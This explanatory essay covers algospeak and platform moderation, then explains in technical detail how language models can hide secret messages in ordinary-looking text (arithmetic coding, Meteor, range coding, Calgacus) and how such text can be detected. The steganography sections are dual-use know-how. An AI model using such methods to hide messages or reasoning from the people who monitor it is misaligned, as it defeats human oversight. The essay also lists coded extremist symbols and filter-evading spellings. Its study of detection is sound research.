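Suspicion grew after January 22, 2026, when American investors took control of TikTok's US business. Within days, users complained that videos criticising the immigration authorities would not upload or got no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. *Dodging the algorithm*, a student column in The DePaulia, reports that many users feel they have censored themselves more carefully since the takeover.

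Users may be unable to find out why a platform removed their post. *TikTok Is Censoring Us* (The Mayday Network, 2026), the only account of one such case, describes a video about the Kremlin's changing explanations for the death of a worker at a Siberian plague institute. TikTok removed the video within minutes in October 2026. The two commentators who run the newsletter suspected that the politics of TikTok's owners were the reason but admitted that they were guessing. The speed suggests that software made the decision, perhaps by misclassifying a video about plague as medical misinformation.

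### Neo-Nazis and the juice box

On TikTok, neo-Nazis combine the number 88 with two lightning-bolt emojis, which stand for the SS insignia. They use a juice-box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and they call Hitler "the Austrian painter". A moderator who removed every post with a lightning bolt would mostly remove unrelated posts, such as those about storms and electric guitars.

A sex educator who writes "seggs" only has to get past the moderation software, and would happily explain the word to anyone who asked. A neo-Nazi also wants deniability, so his codes have to look innocent as well as unfamiliar.

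The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, reported 50 pro-Nazi accounts to TikTok in 2024. TikTok at first found no violations, but a month later nearly half of the accounts were gone. A single coded symbol, such as a juice box emoji, doesn't prove that an account is pro-Nazi, and reviewing a whole account takes much longer than checking one post.

### What happened when Instagram banned tags

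In 2012, after press reports about online communities that treat anorexia as a way of life, Instagram blocked searches for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the effects in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

Researchers found hundreds of misspelled variants of 17 restricted tags, about 40 for each tag on average. The "thigh gap", a space between the thighs that some online communities treat as a sign of thinness, became "thyghgapp". The variants grew more complicated over time. Posts that carried them received 15 to 30 per cent more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often.

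In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed the same community through more than two million posts. They found that newcomers drove the change in spelling. New members adopted the strangest variants, and those who did so tended to stay active longer. Spellings that began as a way to avoid a filter had become a sign of membership.

These results don't prove that banning words makes things worse, though they are often taken as proof. The people most committed to the community had the most reason to learn the new tags. If people with milder problems gave up, the remaining posts would look more severe on average even if nobody had become more ill. The ban was mainly meant for teenagers who would search for "thighgap", find nothing and do something else, and the researchers could not count them. Some members also stopped using hashtags altogether,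 so a study that collects posts by hashtag would miss them.

Evidence from Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion forums, points the other way. Reddit closed several forums in 2015 for harassment, including one devoted to mocking fat people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in 2017 that many of the forums' members left the site, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. Instagram had blocked only some of the words people used to find each other, and those are easier to replace than the forums Reddit closed.

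In Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Chancellor suggested that Instagram could leave the tags searchable but show links to help organisations on the results page, and recommend terms related to recovery instead of similar tags.

### How software reads a euphemism

Newer programs use the surrounding words to tell whether "snow" means weather or cocaine. In one common method, the program hides the suspicious word and uses a language model to predict what would fit in the gap. For "selling clean ____, 80 a gram", the model predicts names of drugs, so if the hidden word was "snow", the program classifies it as a drug term in that sentence. This can work even for a code word that is new to the program, provided that the rest of the sentence is about drugs.

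*Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) found that a context-based method caught far more drug jargon than methods based on particular words, which tended to either miss cases or produce false positives. General-purpose models of the time did worse than specialised ones. In *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025), a small model built to identify euphemisms beat GPT-3.5 and another general model, which interpreted the drug code "7" as morphine.

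Political code is harder, because the sentence often contains fewer clues. A *dog whistle* is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a hostile message for those who know it. In *IYKYK*, short for "if you know, you know", De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, and asked seven language models to identify the groups' special vocabulary. The best model had an F1 score of 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront. F1 combines the share of real code words found with the share of answers that are right, and reaches 100 per cent only if both are perfect.

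Incels terms were easier to decode than Stormfront terms because Incels users build new words from the same few parts, while Stormfront writers more often give an old word a second meaning. A model defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms correctly without examples and 90.3 per cent when given ten posts that used the term. A platform has millions of posts to draw examples from, so codes that a group uses often are the least safe. Current models are much stronger than those in the study, so its scores underestimate what a platform can do now.

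A writer can always disguise a text further, but its intended readers may then find it harder to understand. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) disguised 20 false claims about Covid-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, producing 700 sentences. As the disguise grew heavier, seven language models identified fewer of the claims as false, but they also recovered less of the original meaning. The study used models in place of human readers, who may do better, especially if they share a community's jokes. Still, the pattern fits what Ng observed among Chinese activists, whose most obscure codes also lost their intended readers.

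### Words that depend on the speaker

Software that handles context well can still misjudge a word whose meaning depends on who says it. Some Black, gay and female users use slurs against their own groups as words of affection or pride, which linguists call *reclaiming* them. A post may not show whether its writer belongs to the group.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men and women. Members of the targeted groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or hostile. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the systems beat that, and only after the researchers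 added definitions to their instructions. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It was designed to check requests to chatbots, so this result reflects more on a platform that might use it on posts than on the program itself.

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told a system called ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and hostile posts, and was not much better at telling them apart.

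The low agreement is partly due to disagreement among the human judges. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which gathered those judgements, found that members of the same group barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.21 on a similar scale for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.06 for the slur against Black people. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures mean little. But if members of a group disagree this much, no program can match them all, and a low score against their majority vote partly reflects noise. All the systems did worst on the slur against Black people, where the human judges also agreed least.

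Dialect causes a related error. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that programs trained on common collections of hate speech were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle has run into a similar problem, finding that its coverage of history sets off automated flags.

Users who suffer such errors have a reason to write in code, and their codes then train the software to treat misspellings as a sign that the writer is hiding something. Platforms could reduce the harm by sending doubtful cases to human reviewers who know the community, or by limiting automatic removal to posts where the target is clear. Either change would leave more abuse online for longer, and the people who would see most of it belong to the same groups whose posts are now removed by mistake.

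### Is moderation censorship?

Kendra Calhoun, who teaches anthropology at the University of Illinois, calls algospeak "linguistic self-censorship" and says that TikTok's practices fall hardest on people who are already marginalised. Dash argues that a few very rich owners now decide which words a generation may use, and that people who grew up on these platforms don't realise how extreme this is.

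The argument for calling platform moderation censorship is that a handful of companies carry most public conversation online. If one newspaper rejects a letter, the writer can try others, but a person who leaves a major platform loses an audience that can't easily follow. In 2017 the US Supreme Court called social media "the modern public square". A rule at Meta can silence more people than a censorship law in a small country. People have also long used the word "censorship" for restrictions outside government. The American Civil Liberties Union uses it for the work of private pressure groups as well as officials, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too much censorship" on his own platforms in January 2025.

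The main reply is that choosing what to publish is itself a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting moderation, a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform makes editorial choices when it compiles a feed from other people's posts, as a newspaper does. If the state could forbid those choices in the name of balance, officials would decide what balance means. Defenders of moderation add that removing nothing also silences people, because harassment drives its victims away. A survivor of assault may be able to speak on TikTok only because moderators remove abusive replies.

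The argument that platforms may choose what to carry, as newspaper editors do, is weakest for hidden penalties. A newspaper normally tells authors when it rejects their articles and puts its name on what it prints, but a platform that shows a post to nobody without saying so does neither. The strongest objection to the platforms is therefore their secrecy. They could remedy it by telling users what happened to their posts and why, without having to carry anything they would rather not.

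"Moderation" is a more accurate word than "censorship" for the platforms' own decisions, because a company can close an account but cannot fine or imprison its owner. The remedies differ too, since someone silenced by the state needs a court, but an explanation, an appeal or a rival platform may be more useful to someone silenced by a company. A removal ordered by officials is censorship, but users can rarely prove that officials gave the order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts about Covid-19 and elections had disappeared accused the US government of pressing the platforms to remove them. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the removals.

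## How can a language model hide a message in ordinary-looking text?

People who write "unalive" or post a juice-box emoji depend on observers not knowing the code or not understanding the context. Steganography is meant to work even when the observer knows the method and lacks only the key. Language models have made steganography far more practical, because a program that picks words by chance can just as easily use a secret message to pick them.

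### Synonyms and invisible characters

Older methods usually start with a finished text and alter it slightly. The simplest methods change only the formatting. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes several characters with no width. A writer can use one for 0 and another for 1, and put hundreds of them between two letters of "Hello" without changing how the word looks on screen. Other writers vary the spaces between words, or replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

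Yan and colleagues point out that such marks often disappear when an observer normalises a post or somebody copies the text into another program. They are also easy to find, because a single search picks out invisible characters, and a greeting that displays five letters but takes up as much storage as a thousand is hard to explain.

A message hidden in the choice of synonyms survives copying. Alice and Bob might agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, and do the same for other pairs. Each choice between the two words hides one bit, but only where both words fit the sentence. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) cites a capacity of about 2 bits per tweet for methods that edit existing text. At that rate, the Pershing cable's hidden text, which needs 120 bits, would take about 60 tweets.

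Swapping words also changes how often they appear, as Anderson warned. If English writers choose "big" over "large" nine times out of ten, but Alice's secret bits make her choose it only half the time, anyone who counts the words will find too many uses of "large". Rewriting whole sentences produces more natural text, but each sentence has few good paraphrases, so it can hide very little.

### Letting the message choose the words

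Alice can let her message replace the random number that normally picks each token, provided the message looks random too.

The bits of ordinary text don't look random. In the usual computer encoding of English, for example, every eighth bit is 0. Alice therefore encrypts the message before hiding it. Her program uses a key she shares with Bob to produce a long stream of bits that look like coin tosses, then flips each message bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream. Bob uses the same key to produce the same stream and flip the bits back. To anyone without the key, the encrypted message looks random.

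Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be", and the model allows four continuations:

| Next token | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 1/2 | 0 |
| rainy | 1/4 | 10 |
| windy | 1/8 | 110 |
| cold | 1/8 | 111 |

If the encrypted message begins 11001, the program finds the code that matches its opening bits, 110, and writes "windy". It then crosses off those three bits and runs the model again on the longer text. The next token will depend on the remaining bits, which start with 01.

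Bob runs the same model on the same opening words and gets the same table. He sees "windy" and writes down 110. No code in the table is the beginning of another, so he always knows where one ends.

Random bits start with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each. Each word therefore appears exactly as often as it would if Alice were hiding nothing. An observer with the same model can rebuild the table and recover the bits 110, but without the key he can't tell them from random ones.

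If a model's four possible next tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, using the message's bits to choose between them hides 1 bit half the time, 2 bits a quarter of the time and 3 bits a quarter of the time, or 1.75 bits on average. This average equals the entropy of the choice, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the tokens, where p is each token's probability. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0 and the choice can't hide anything.

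### When the codes don't fit

The weather example works perfectly because every probability is a half, a quarter or an eighth. Real probabilities rarely fit a code this well. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best codes are 0, 10 and 11, and random bits then produce the tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The rarest token appears two and a half times as often as it should.

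Giving shorter codes to more likely tokens is called Huffman coding. Here it hides 1.5 bits per choice, more than the entropy of 1.3 bits, because Alice picks tokens with different probabilities than the model would.

Huffman coding distorts the text most where the next word is nearly certain. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which "coli" almost has to come next. Huffman coding assigns "coli" the code 0, so a random message leads to some other word half the time. A reader might notice this without any software.

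An older method has a cruder version of the same fault. It divides the whole vocabulary at random into bins, gives each bin a string of bits, and has the program choose the likeliest word in the bin that the message calls for. If "York" is in a different bin, the program can't use it to complete "General Pershing sails from New" and has to choose a less likely word.

Designers can reduce the problem by dropping unlikely tokens before they assign codes. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, gave Llama 2 two sample sentences to imitate and discarded every token with a probability below 0.5 per cent. If only one token was left, the program raised the temperature at the following steps until there was a choice again. In their example, the program hides "Meet me at 9 pm" in "Wow, nice vibe off here today!" It used the secret bits to choose "off" from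 five remaining tokens, and a friend would probably take the word for a typing error.

### Reading the message as a number

Ziegler and colleagues nearly eliminated the distortion by replacing separate codes for each token with *arithmetic coding*, a data compression technique that they ran in reverse.

In the earlier example, the text so far is "The parcel arrived on", and the ranges for the next word are 0 to 0.30 for "Monday", 0.30 to 0.55 for "Tuesday", 0.55 to 0.80 for "Friday" and 0.80 to 1 for "time". Alice's program uses the encrypted message in place of a random number. It puts "0." in front of the message and reads the result as a binary fraction. If the message is 1001111, the fraction is about 0.617 in decimal, so the program writes "Friday".

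The program then divides the range from 0.55 to 0.80 among the tokens that could follow "Friday", in proportion to their probabilities. If "morning" has a probability of 0.4 and comes first, it covers 0.55 to 0.65. The number 0.617 falls in that range, so the program chooses "morning" and divides 0.55 to 0.65 in the same way. Each token narrows the range, and the program stops when only one message fits. Bob follows the same steps from the finished text and ends with the same range.

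With this method, a token doesn't have to encode a whole number of bits. "Friday" has a probability of 0.25, so choosing it narrows the range to a quarter of its size and encodes 2 bits. "Monday" has a probability of 0.30, so it encodes about 1.74 bits.

Ziegler and colleagues tested arithmetic coding on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it the first three sentences of news articles and had it write the next sentence with a random message hidden in it. When they left the model's probabilities unchanged, the relative entropy between the stegotext and the model's ordinary output was 0.00000004, which is almost zero.

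People were harder to satisfy. Paid online workers judged whether each sentence was a likely continuation of the article. At up to 3 hidden bits per word, they accepted GPT-2's sentences more than half the time, but they accepted them as often as the real ones only at about 1 bit per word. Matching the real sentences required lowering the temperature to 0.4, which moved GPT-2's output away from its normal probabilities.

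So the text that best fooled people would not be the hardest for a program to detect. Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared several older methods. As these methods hid more bits per word, their text became statistically closer to real film reviews and tweets but read worse. This is probably because real people often choose unusual words. A program that picks only the likeliest words writes smoothly but too predictably. If it picks less likely words using a weak model, its text matches the overall statistics of human writing, but the individual sentences read badly.

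### Meteor and predictable words

In arithmetic coding, the probabilities become less accurate as the range gets very narrow, because a computer keeps a limited number of digits. Kaptchuk and colleagues also argue that the method is insecure against an observer who has the model, because it uses the same random bits for more than one token. They designed *Meteor* to avoid this problem and to handle places where there is no choice of next word.

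Kaptchuk and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", after which hardly anything but "Rex" can follow. A keyed program like the one Anderson sketched for the prisoners fails here, because if "Rex" gives the wrong bit, the model will keep producing "Rex" however often Alice tries. When they tried a method of this kind with GPT-2 on a 16-byte (128-bit) message, it failed every time.

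They tried two repairs. Skipping the predictable tokens cut the failure rate to 10 per cent or less, but left a bias that an observer could measure. Grouping tokens until each group had enough entropy was secure but very slow. Encoding the 16 bytes took about 500 tokens at the most lenient setting, which made the stegotext 149 times as long as the message.

Meteor instead lets the amount hidden vary from token to token. For each token, the program does the following:

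1. It takes the next 32 bits of the message and flips some of them according to 32 fresh bits that it produces from the key.
2. It reads the result as a number between 0 and 1 and writes the token whose stretch contains that number.
3. It checks which opening binary digits all the numbers in that stretch share. Bob can work out those digits from the token, so the program crosses off that many bits of the message and goes on to the next token.

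In the parcel example, every number in the stretch for "time" starts with 11 in binary, so that word gives Bob two bits. "Monday" and "Friday" give him one bit each. "Tuesday" covers 0.30 to 0.55, which includes numbers on both sides of 0.5, so it gives him no bits. "Rex" covers nearly the whole line and usually gives him no bits either. When a word gives no bits, the program uses the same message bits again for the next token, so the message is undamaged.

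The fresh bits in step 1 matter most after a word such as "Tuesday". Without them, the program would reuse the same number for the next token. An observer with the model would know that the number was between 0.30 and 0.55 and could predict the next word with some confidence. With new bits each time, the observer can't learn anything about the next number from the previous word.

Meteor wastes capacity because it hides only whole bits that every number in a stretch shares. In the parcel example it hides 0.95 bits on average, while the entropy is 1.99 bits. Much of the waste comes from the order of the tokens on the line. Putting "Tuesday" first, then "Friday", "Monday" and "time", raises the average to 1.7 bits without changing the probabilities. On GPT-2, reordering the tokens raised Meteor's capacity from 3.09 to 4.11 bits per token.

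Kaptchuk and colleagues used their method, Meteor, to hide "Attack@Dawn" in text that GPT-2 generated to follow a sentence about the asteroid that struck Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. The text included a nonsensical comparison of how much vegetation the Earth lost in the Pliocene and the Jurassic. The nonsense came from GPT-2, which often wrote that way even without a hidden message, so Meteor's output improves as the model does.

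### Range coding

Yan and Murawaki also narrow a range, but they write the message as a whole number. In their example, a 16-bit message is the number 20,219, and the range starts as 0 to 65,536. The first token has a probability of 0.65, so it covers the part of the range up to about 42,598. Because 20,219 falls in that part, the program writes that token and continues with the smaller range. It stops when the midpoint of the range rounds to 20,219.

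Near the end, when few whole numbers are left in the range, the method no longer picks tokens as often as their probabilities require. Suppose the range has shrunk to 0 to 3, so the message can only be 0, 1 or 2, and the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They cover 0 to 1.8, 1.8 to 2.7 and 2.7 to 3. Messages 0 and 1 lead to the first token, message 2 leads to the second, and no message leads to the third, so the program never writes a token that should appear one time in ten.

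To fix this, Yan and Murawaki move the number before the program chooses each token. The program uses the key to draw a random distance, no longer than the current range, and moves the number that far. If the number passes the end of the range, it continues from the beginning. It can land anywhere in the range, including between whole numbers, so the program chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Yan and Murawaki prove that the relative entropy is zero at every step.

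Bob has the key, so he knows every distance. He narrows the range using the tokens he received, then undoes the moves from last to first and rounds the result to a whole number. He and Alice must agree on the length of the message beforehand, because the length sets the size of the starting range.

### How much text does a message need?

Yan and Murawaki compared several methods on GPT-2, using each to hide random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts. The table also includes two intermediate designs. Discop (2023) makes several copies of the model's probabilities, shifts each along the line by a different amount, and uses the message to choose which copy to draw from. SparSamp (2025) combines the message with pseudo-random numbers to pick the tokens.

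| Method | Bits hidden per token | Share of entropy used | Bits hidden per second | Keeps the model's probabilities exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 5.86 | 99.8% | 1,025 | No, but very nearly |
| Meteor | 4.17 | 72.0% | 950 | No |
| Meteor, tokens reordered | 4.77 | 82.1% | 25 | No |
| Discop, tokens reordered | 5.58 | 95.2% | 44 | Yes |
| SparSamp | 5.74 | 96.8% | 1,268 | Yes |
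| Range coding with moves | 5.93 | 99.98% | 1,555 | Yes |

At 5.93 bits per token, the 120-bit Pershing message would fit in 21 tokens, or about 16 words, compared with the 24 words in the cable.

Running the language model takes most of the time. Range coding and plain Meteor both produced between 220 and 270 tokens per second, so the difference in how fast they hide a message comes mainly from how much each token hides. With reordering, however, sorting about 50,000 tokens at every step cut Meteor to around five tokens per second. On two other models, range coding was the second fastest method. A one-kilobyte message (8,192 bits) took 13.5 seconds on GPT-2.

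Studies disagree about the entry for Meteor's probabilities. In their own comparison, Kaptchuk and colleagues found Meteor's output closer to the model than arithmetic coding's, and almost as close as ordinary output. Yan and Murawaki found more distortion in Meteor than in arithmetic coding. The two teams measured distortion differently. Meteor's design makes every number equally likely, so the remaining distortion probably comes from how a particular program rounds the probabilities.

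Speed is a bigger problem on weaker machines. Kaptchuk and colleagues needed about 18 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card to load GPT-2, hide a 160-byte message and recover it. The same process took 82 seconds on a laptop without a graphics card. In a separate test, hiding a message took nearly eight minutes on a simulated iPhone X, compared with seven seconds on the desktop. Phones have become much faster since 2021, but people also want to run larger models on them.

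All these capacities come from GPT-2, which often spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Newer models predict text better, and companies train them to give dependable answers, so they tend to put most of the probability on one token. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) describe this low entropy as a severe limit on capacity and offer a scheme that uses more of the available entropy. But no scheme that preserves the model's probabilities can hide more bits on average than the entropy. If a model averaged half a bit of entropy per token, the Pershing message would need at least 240 tokens, or about 180 words. To hide more in each token, Alice can ask for a kind of text that allows more possible next words, such as an invented diary, or raise the temperature and accept odder sentences.

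She can also spread the message across several texts. *HiTMS* (2026) describes a system that splits one message among several chatbot replies, which the model writes at the same time. The key determines which reply carries which part, and some replies are decoys that carry nothing. Splitting the message this way mainly saves computing time, because a graphics card can work on many replies at once.

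Alice also needs to see the model's probabilities, which companies often don't show to chatbot users. She can see them by running an open model on her own computer. Yan and colleagues describe a method from 2024, LLM-Stega, that needs only an ordinary chatbot. The sender and receiver share sets of keywords and a secret table that links them to bits. The message's bits determine which keywords to use, and the chatbot writes a text around them. Such methods are much easier to use, but researchers have studied them far less.

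### Calgacus: hiding a text in another of the same length

If the secret is ordinary prose, a model can shorten it before hiding it. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues did this by treating the secret as if it already contained a hidden message and extracting bits from it. Because the model predicts English well, this produced a short string of bits that looked nearly random. They then hid those bits in a new text in the usual way. The new text was about as long as the secret because the same model did both jobs. In one example, they hid a warning about a stalker in a paragraph about Kim Jong Il that mentioned a North Korean ruler who never existed.

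*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) presents a simpler method called Calgacus, after a Caledonian chieftain to whom the historian Tacitus gave a famous speech against the Roman empire. The method uses only the *rank* of each token, meaning its place in the model's list from most to least probable, and needs no codes or fractions.

1. Alice runs the model over her secret text and writes down the rank of each token, given the tokens before it.
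2. She gives the model a secret prompt, which serves as the key and sets the subject of the new text.
3. The model writes the new text, but at each step the program picks the token with the next rank on her list instead of drawing one by chance.

In the paper's main example, the secret is a protest against Julius Caesar and the prompt asks for a perfect roast boar with mint sauce. The first six tokens come out like this:

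| Secret text | The | current | government | has | repeatedly | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 69 | 77 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| New text | How | lovely | served | with | sweet | roasted |

Bob starts the model with the same secret prompt, runs it over the recipe and writes down each token's rank, which again gives 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. He then starts the model without the prompt and picks the token with each rank in turn to recover the protest. As with the other methods, he needs the same model and the same probabilities as Alice. With a different prompt, the same ranks turned the protest into a speech in praise of Caesar.

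The new text reads well only if the model can easily predict the secret. An ordinary English sentence has mostly low ranks, so the program mostly picks likely words for the new text. Norelli and Bronstein also hid a chess game and some computer code, but the new text was garbled when the secret was a poem in the dialect of Rome or a string of 32 random-looking characters. The other methods start by encrypting the message. If Alice did that here, the ranks would be so high that the new text would be gibberish, so Calgacus has to hide the message unencrypted and rely on the secrecy of the prompt.

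The first few words of a text are the hardest to predict, so the highest ranks tend to come at the start, where they can lead the new text away from its subject. In one example, about a footballer, the fifth token had rank 14,474. The researchers suggest reversing the list of ranks so that the unlikely words come at the end, when the subject is already established.

The quality of the text also depends on the model. GPT-2 was too weak. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 hid the protest in 5 seconds on a laptop with a graphics card and recovered it in 4.6 seconds. Gemma 3, a larger model, took almost a minute for each task and was not clearly better. Even in Llama 3's recipe, most steps begin with "Pre-", and one ingredient, "garlic herb crêotes", doesn't exist.

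### The Reddit test

To test whether such texts look plausible, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts and comments and cut each to 85 tokens. All were newer than Llama 3, so the model could not have seen them in training. They then used Llama 3 to calculate the probability of each text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of these real texts varied enormously.

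They chose three of the posts as secrets, one of average probability, one well above average and one well below. They hid each secret in 100 new texts using different prompts. The new texts' probabilities all fell within the range of the real posts, unlike those of random English words and random characters.

On average, though, the new texts were less probable than the posts they hid, despite having the same ranks, because tokens of the same rank can have very different probabilities. Norelli and Bronstein give the example of a sentence about the Gallic wars that ends with "Gaius Julius", after which Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 per cent. In ordinary generation, "Caesar" would nearly always follow, but in Calgacus it follows only if the next rank on the list is 1. In an *Economist* article that the researchers analysed, only about 40 per cent of the tokens had rank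 1.

Reusing the secret text's token ranks can make the new text much less probable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one choice is nearly certain, with a probability of 0.95 for the top token and 0.002 for the fifth, and another is open, with 0.10 for the top token and 0.05 for the fifth. The secret text has rank 1 at the nearly certain choice and then rank 5 at the open one, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The new text has the same ranks in the same order, but its open choice comes first, so its probability is 0.10 × 0.002, or 0.0002, which is more than 200 times lower.

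Someone with both texts can therefore usually tell which is the original by computing which is more probable under a language model. Norelli and Bronstein got the same result with a different model, Phi-3. The rule fails for some prompts, which produce texts about as probable as the original.

An observer normally has only the new text, so he can't make this comparison. But falling within the Reddit range does not protect Alice much, because the range is easy to hit. It covers everything from careful prose to slang and typing errors. The test also used only three secrets and gave each text a single total. An observer who checks the text token by token can count how often a nearly certain word is missing, such as "Caesar" after "Gaius Julius", and people rarely leave out such words without a good reason.

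## Can text that hides a message be detected?

Calgacus picks tokens at different rates from the model it runs on, so counting missing words can expose it. Every test of a suspicious text relies on some difference of this kind. Researchers call such testing *steganalysis*, whether in text, pictures or sound.

### How far apart are the two kinds of text?

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard measure of how much stegotext, which hides a message, differs from ordinary cover text. He set it out in full in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000). An observer must decide whether a text is cover text or stegotext, and can err by accusing an innocent writer or by missing a hidden message. Cachin assumes that the observer knows the probability of every possible text in both cases and lacks only the key.

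*Relative entropy*, or D, measures in bits how much the probability distributions of cover text and stegotext differ. If a text has probability p as cover text and q as stegotext, D is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Processing the text cannot increase D, so a more sophisticated program can't overcome the limit that a small D places on detection.

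The Huffman code in the previous section turned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. For one token, D is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.158 + 0.079 − 0.132 ≈ 0.105 bits.

Cachin considers an observer who never accuses an innocent person, for instance because outside rules protect them. Such an observer misses at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the stegotexts. The observer sorts all texts into two piles, flagged and unflagged. Every innocent text goes into the unflagged pile, along with the fraction β of stegotexts that the observer misses. If texts are distinguished only by their pile, the relative entropy between innocent texts and stegotexts is log₂(1/β). Sorting can't increase relative entropy, so log₂(1/β) is at most D, and β is at least 2^(−D).

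When D is 0.105 bits, the observer catches at most 7 per cent of one-token texts. D adds up over independent choices, so 50 tokens with the same odds give about 5.2 bits, and the most the observer can catch rises to about 97 per cent.

No observer can reach these ceilings against this code. Any sequence of the three tokens can occur in innocent text, so an observer who never accuses an innocent person can't flag anything. He does much better if he accepts a few false positives. The best test compares how probable the text is if it hides a message with how probable it is if it doesn't. Here that means counting the third token, because the code makes it two and a half times as common.

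| Length of text | D | Most that a test with no false positives could catch | Rule that allows some false positives | Stegotexts caught | Innocent texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.105 | 7% | Flag the third token | 25% | 10% |
| 50 tokens | 5.2 | 97% | Flag 10 or more third tokens | 84% | 2.5% |
| 200 tokens | 20.9 | over 99.99% | Flag 35 or more third tokens | 99.6% | 0.08% |

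A distortion that is weak evidence in one word is therefore close to conclusive in a text of 150 words. Detection takes even less text when the next word is nearly certain. If the three probabilities were 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the same code would give a D of about 0.72 bits for a single token. An observer who flagged every text that used anything but the expected word would catch half the stegotexts and wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent texts.

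### The square root law

Alice can make a flawed code safer by using it rarely. Suppose she and Bob use their key to pick a few positions in each letter to carry the message, and the program fills the rest by ordinary chance. At each position they pick, the code raises the chance of the third token by 0.15. In an innocent letter of n tokens, the number of third tokens varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √n. To keep the excess of third tokens within one standard deviation, Alice can use at most 2 × √n positions.

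A 100-token letter can safely hide 30 bits, using 20 positions. A 10,000-token text can hide 300 bits, using 200 positions, so a hundred times as much text hides only ten times as many bits. The 120-bit Pershing message would need about 1,600 tokens. The limit applies to the total length of Alice's writing, whether she sends one long letter or many short ones, so the more she writes, the smaller the share of it that can safely carry hidden bits.

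Researchers call this the square root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments with three real methods of hiding data in images and four ways of detecting it, and the results closely matched the law. Although these experiments used images, the arithmetic above doesn't depend on the medium. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, treats the law as a sound rule of thumb for imperfect methods. With a perfect method, the amount Alice can safely hide grows in proportion to the length of the text.

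### A warden with limited time

If their random bits are truly random, Discop, SparSamp and range coding with moves are perfect in this sense, because they keep the model's probabilities exactly and so have a D of zero. In practice, a program stretches a short key into a long stream of bits that only look random, so a warden with unlimited time could try every possible key on a letter and notice that one produces a readable message.

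Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, therefore defined security against a warden whose time is limited. The definition works like a game:

1. The warden may draw as many samples of ordinary communication as he likes, given any earlier exchange.
2. He then gets a second source of texts. Either it is Alice's program, which hides messages that the warden himself chooses, or it produces ordinary communication of the same length.
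3. He guesses which of the two it is.

The system is secure if no warden with limited time and a limited number of texts can detect hidden messages noticeably better than chance. The test lets him choose the hidden messages, which makes it stricter than real life, where he doesn't know what Alice wants to say.

Hopper and his colleagues proved that secure systems for hiding messages exist if one-way functions do, meaning calculations that are easy to perform but impractical to reverse. Most cryptography rests on the same assumption. They showed that any warden who could detect the hidden messages could also be used to distinguish the output of a keyed function from pure chance, which would break the cryptography. The messages are therefore hidden from the warden as long as the keyed function is secure. Newer proofs take a similar form. *SparSamp* (2025) proves that nobody with limited time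 can distinguish tokens picked with random numbers that the message has altered from tokens picked with ordinary random numbers.

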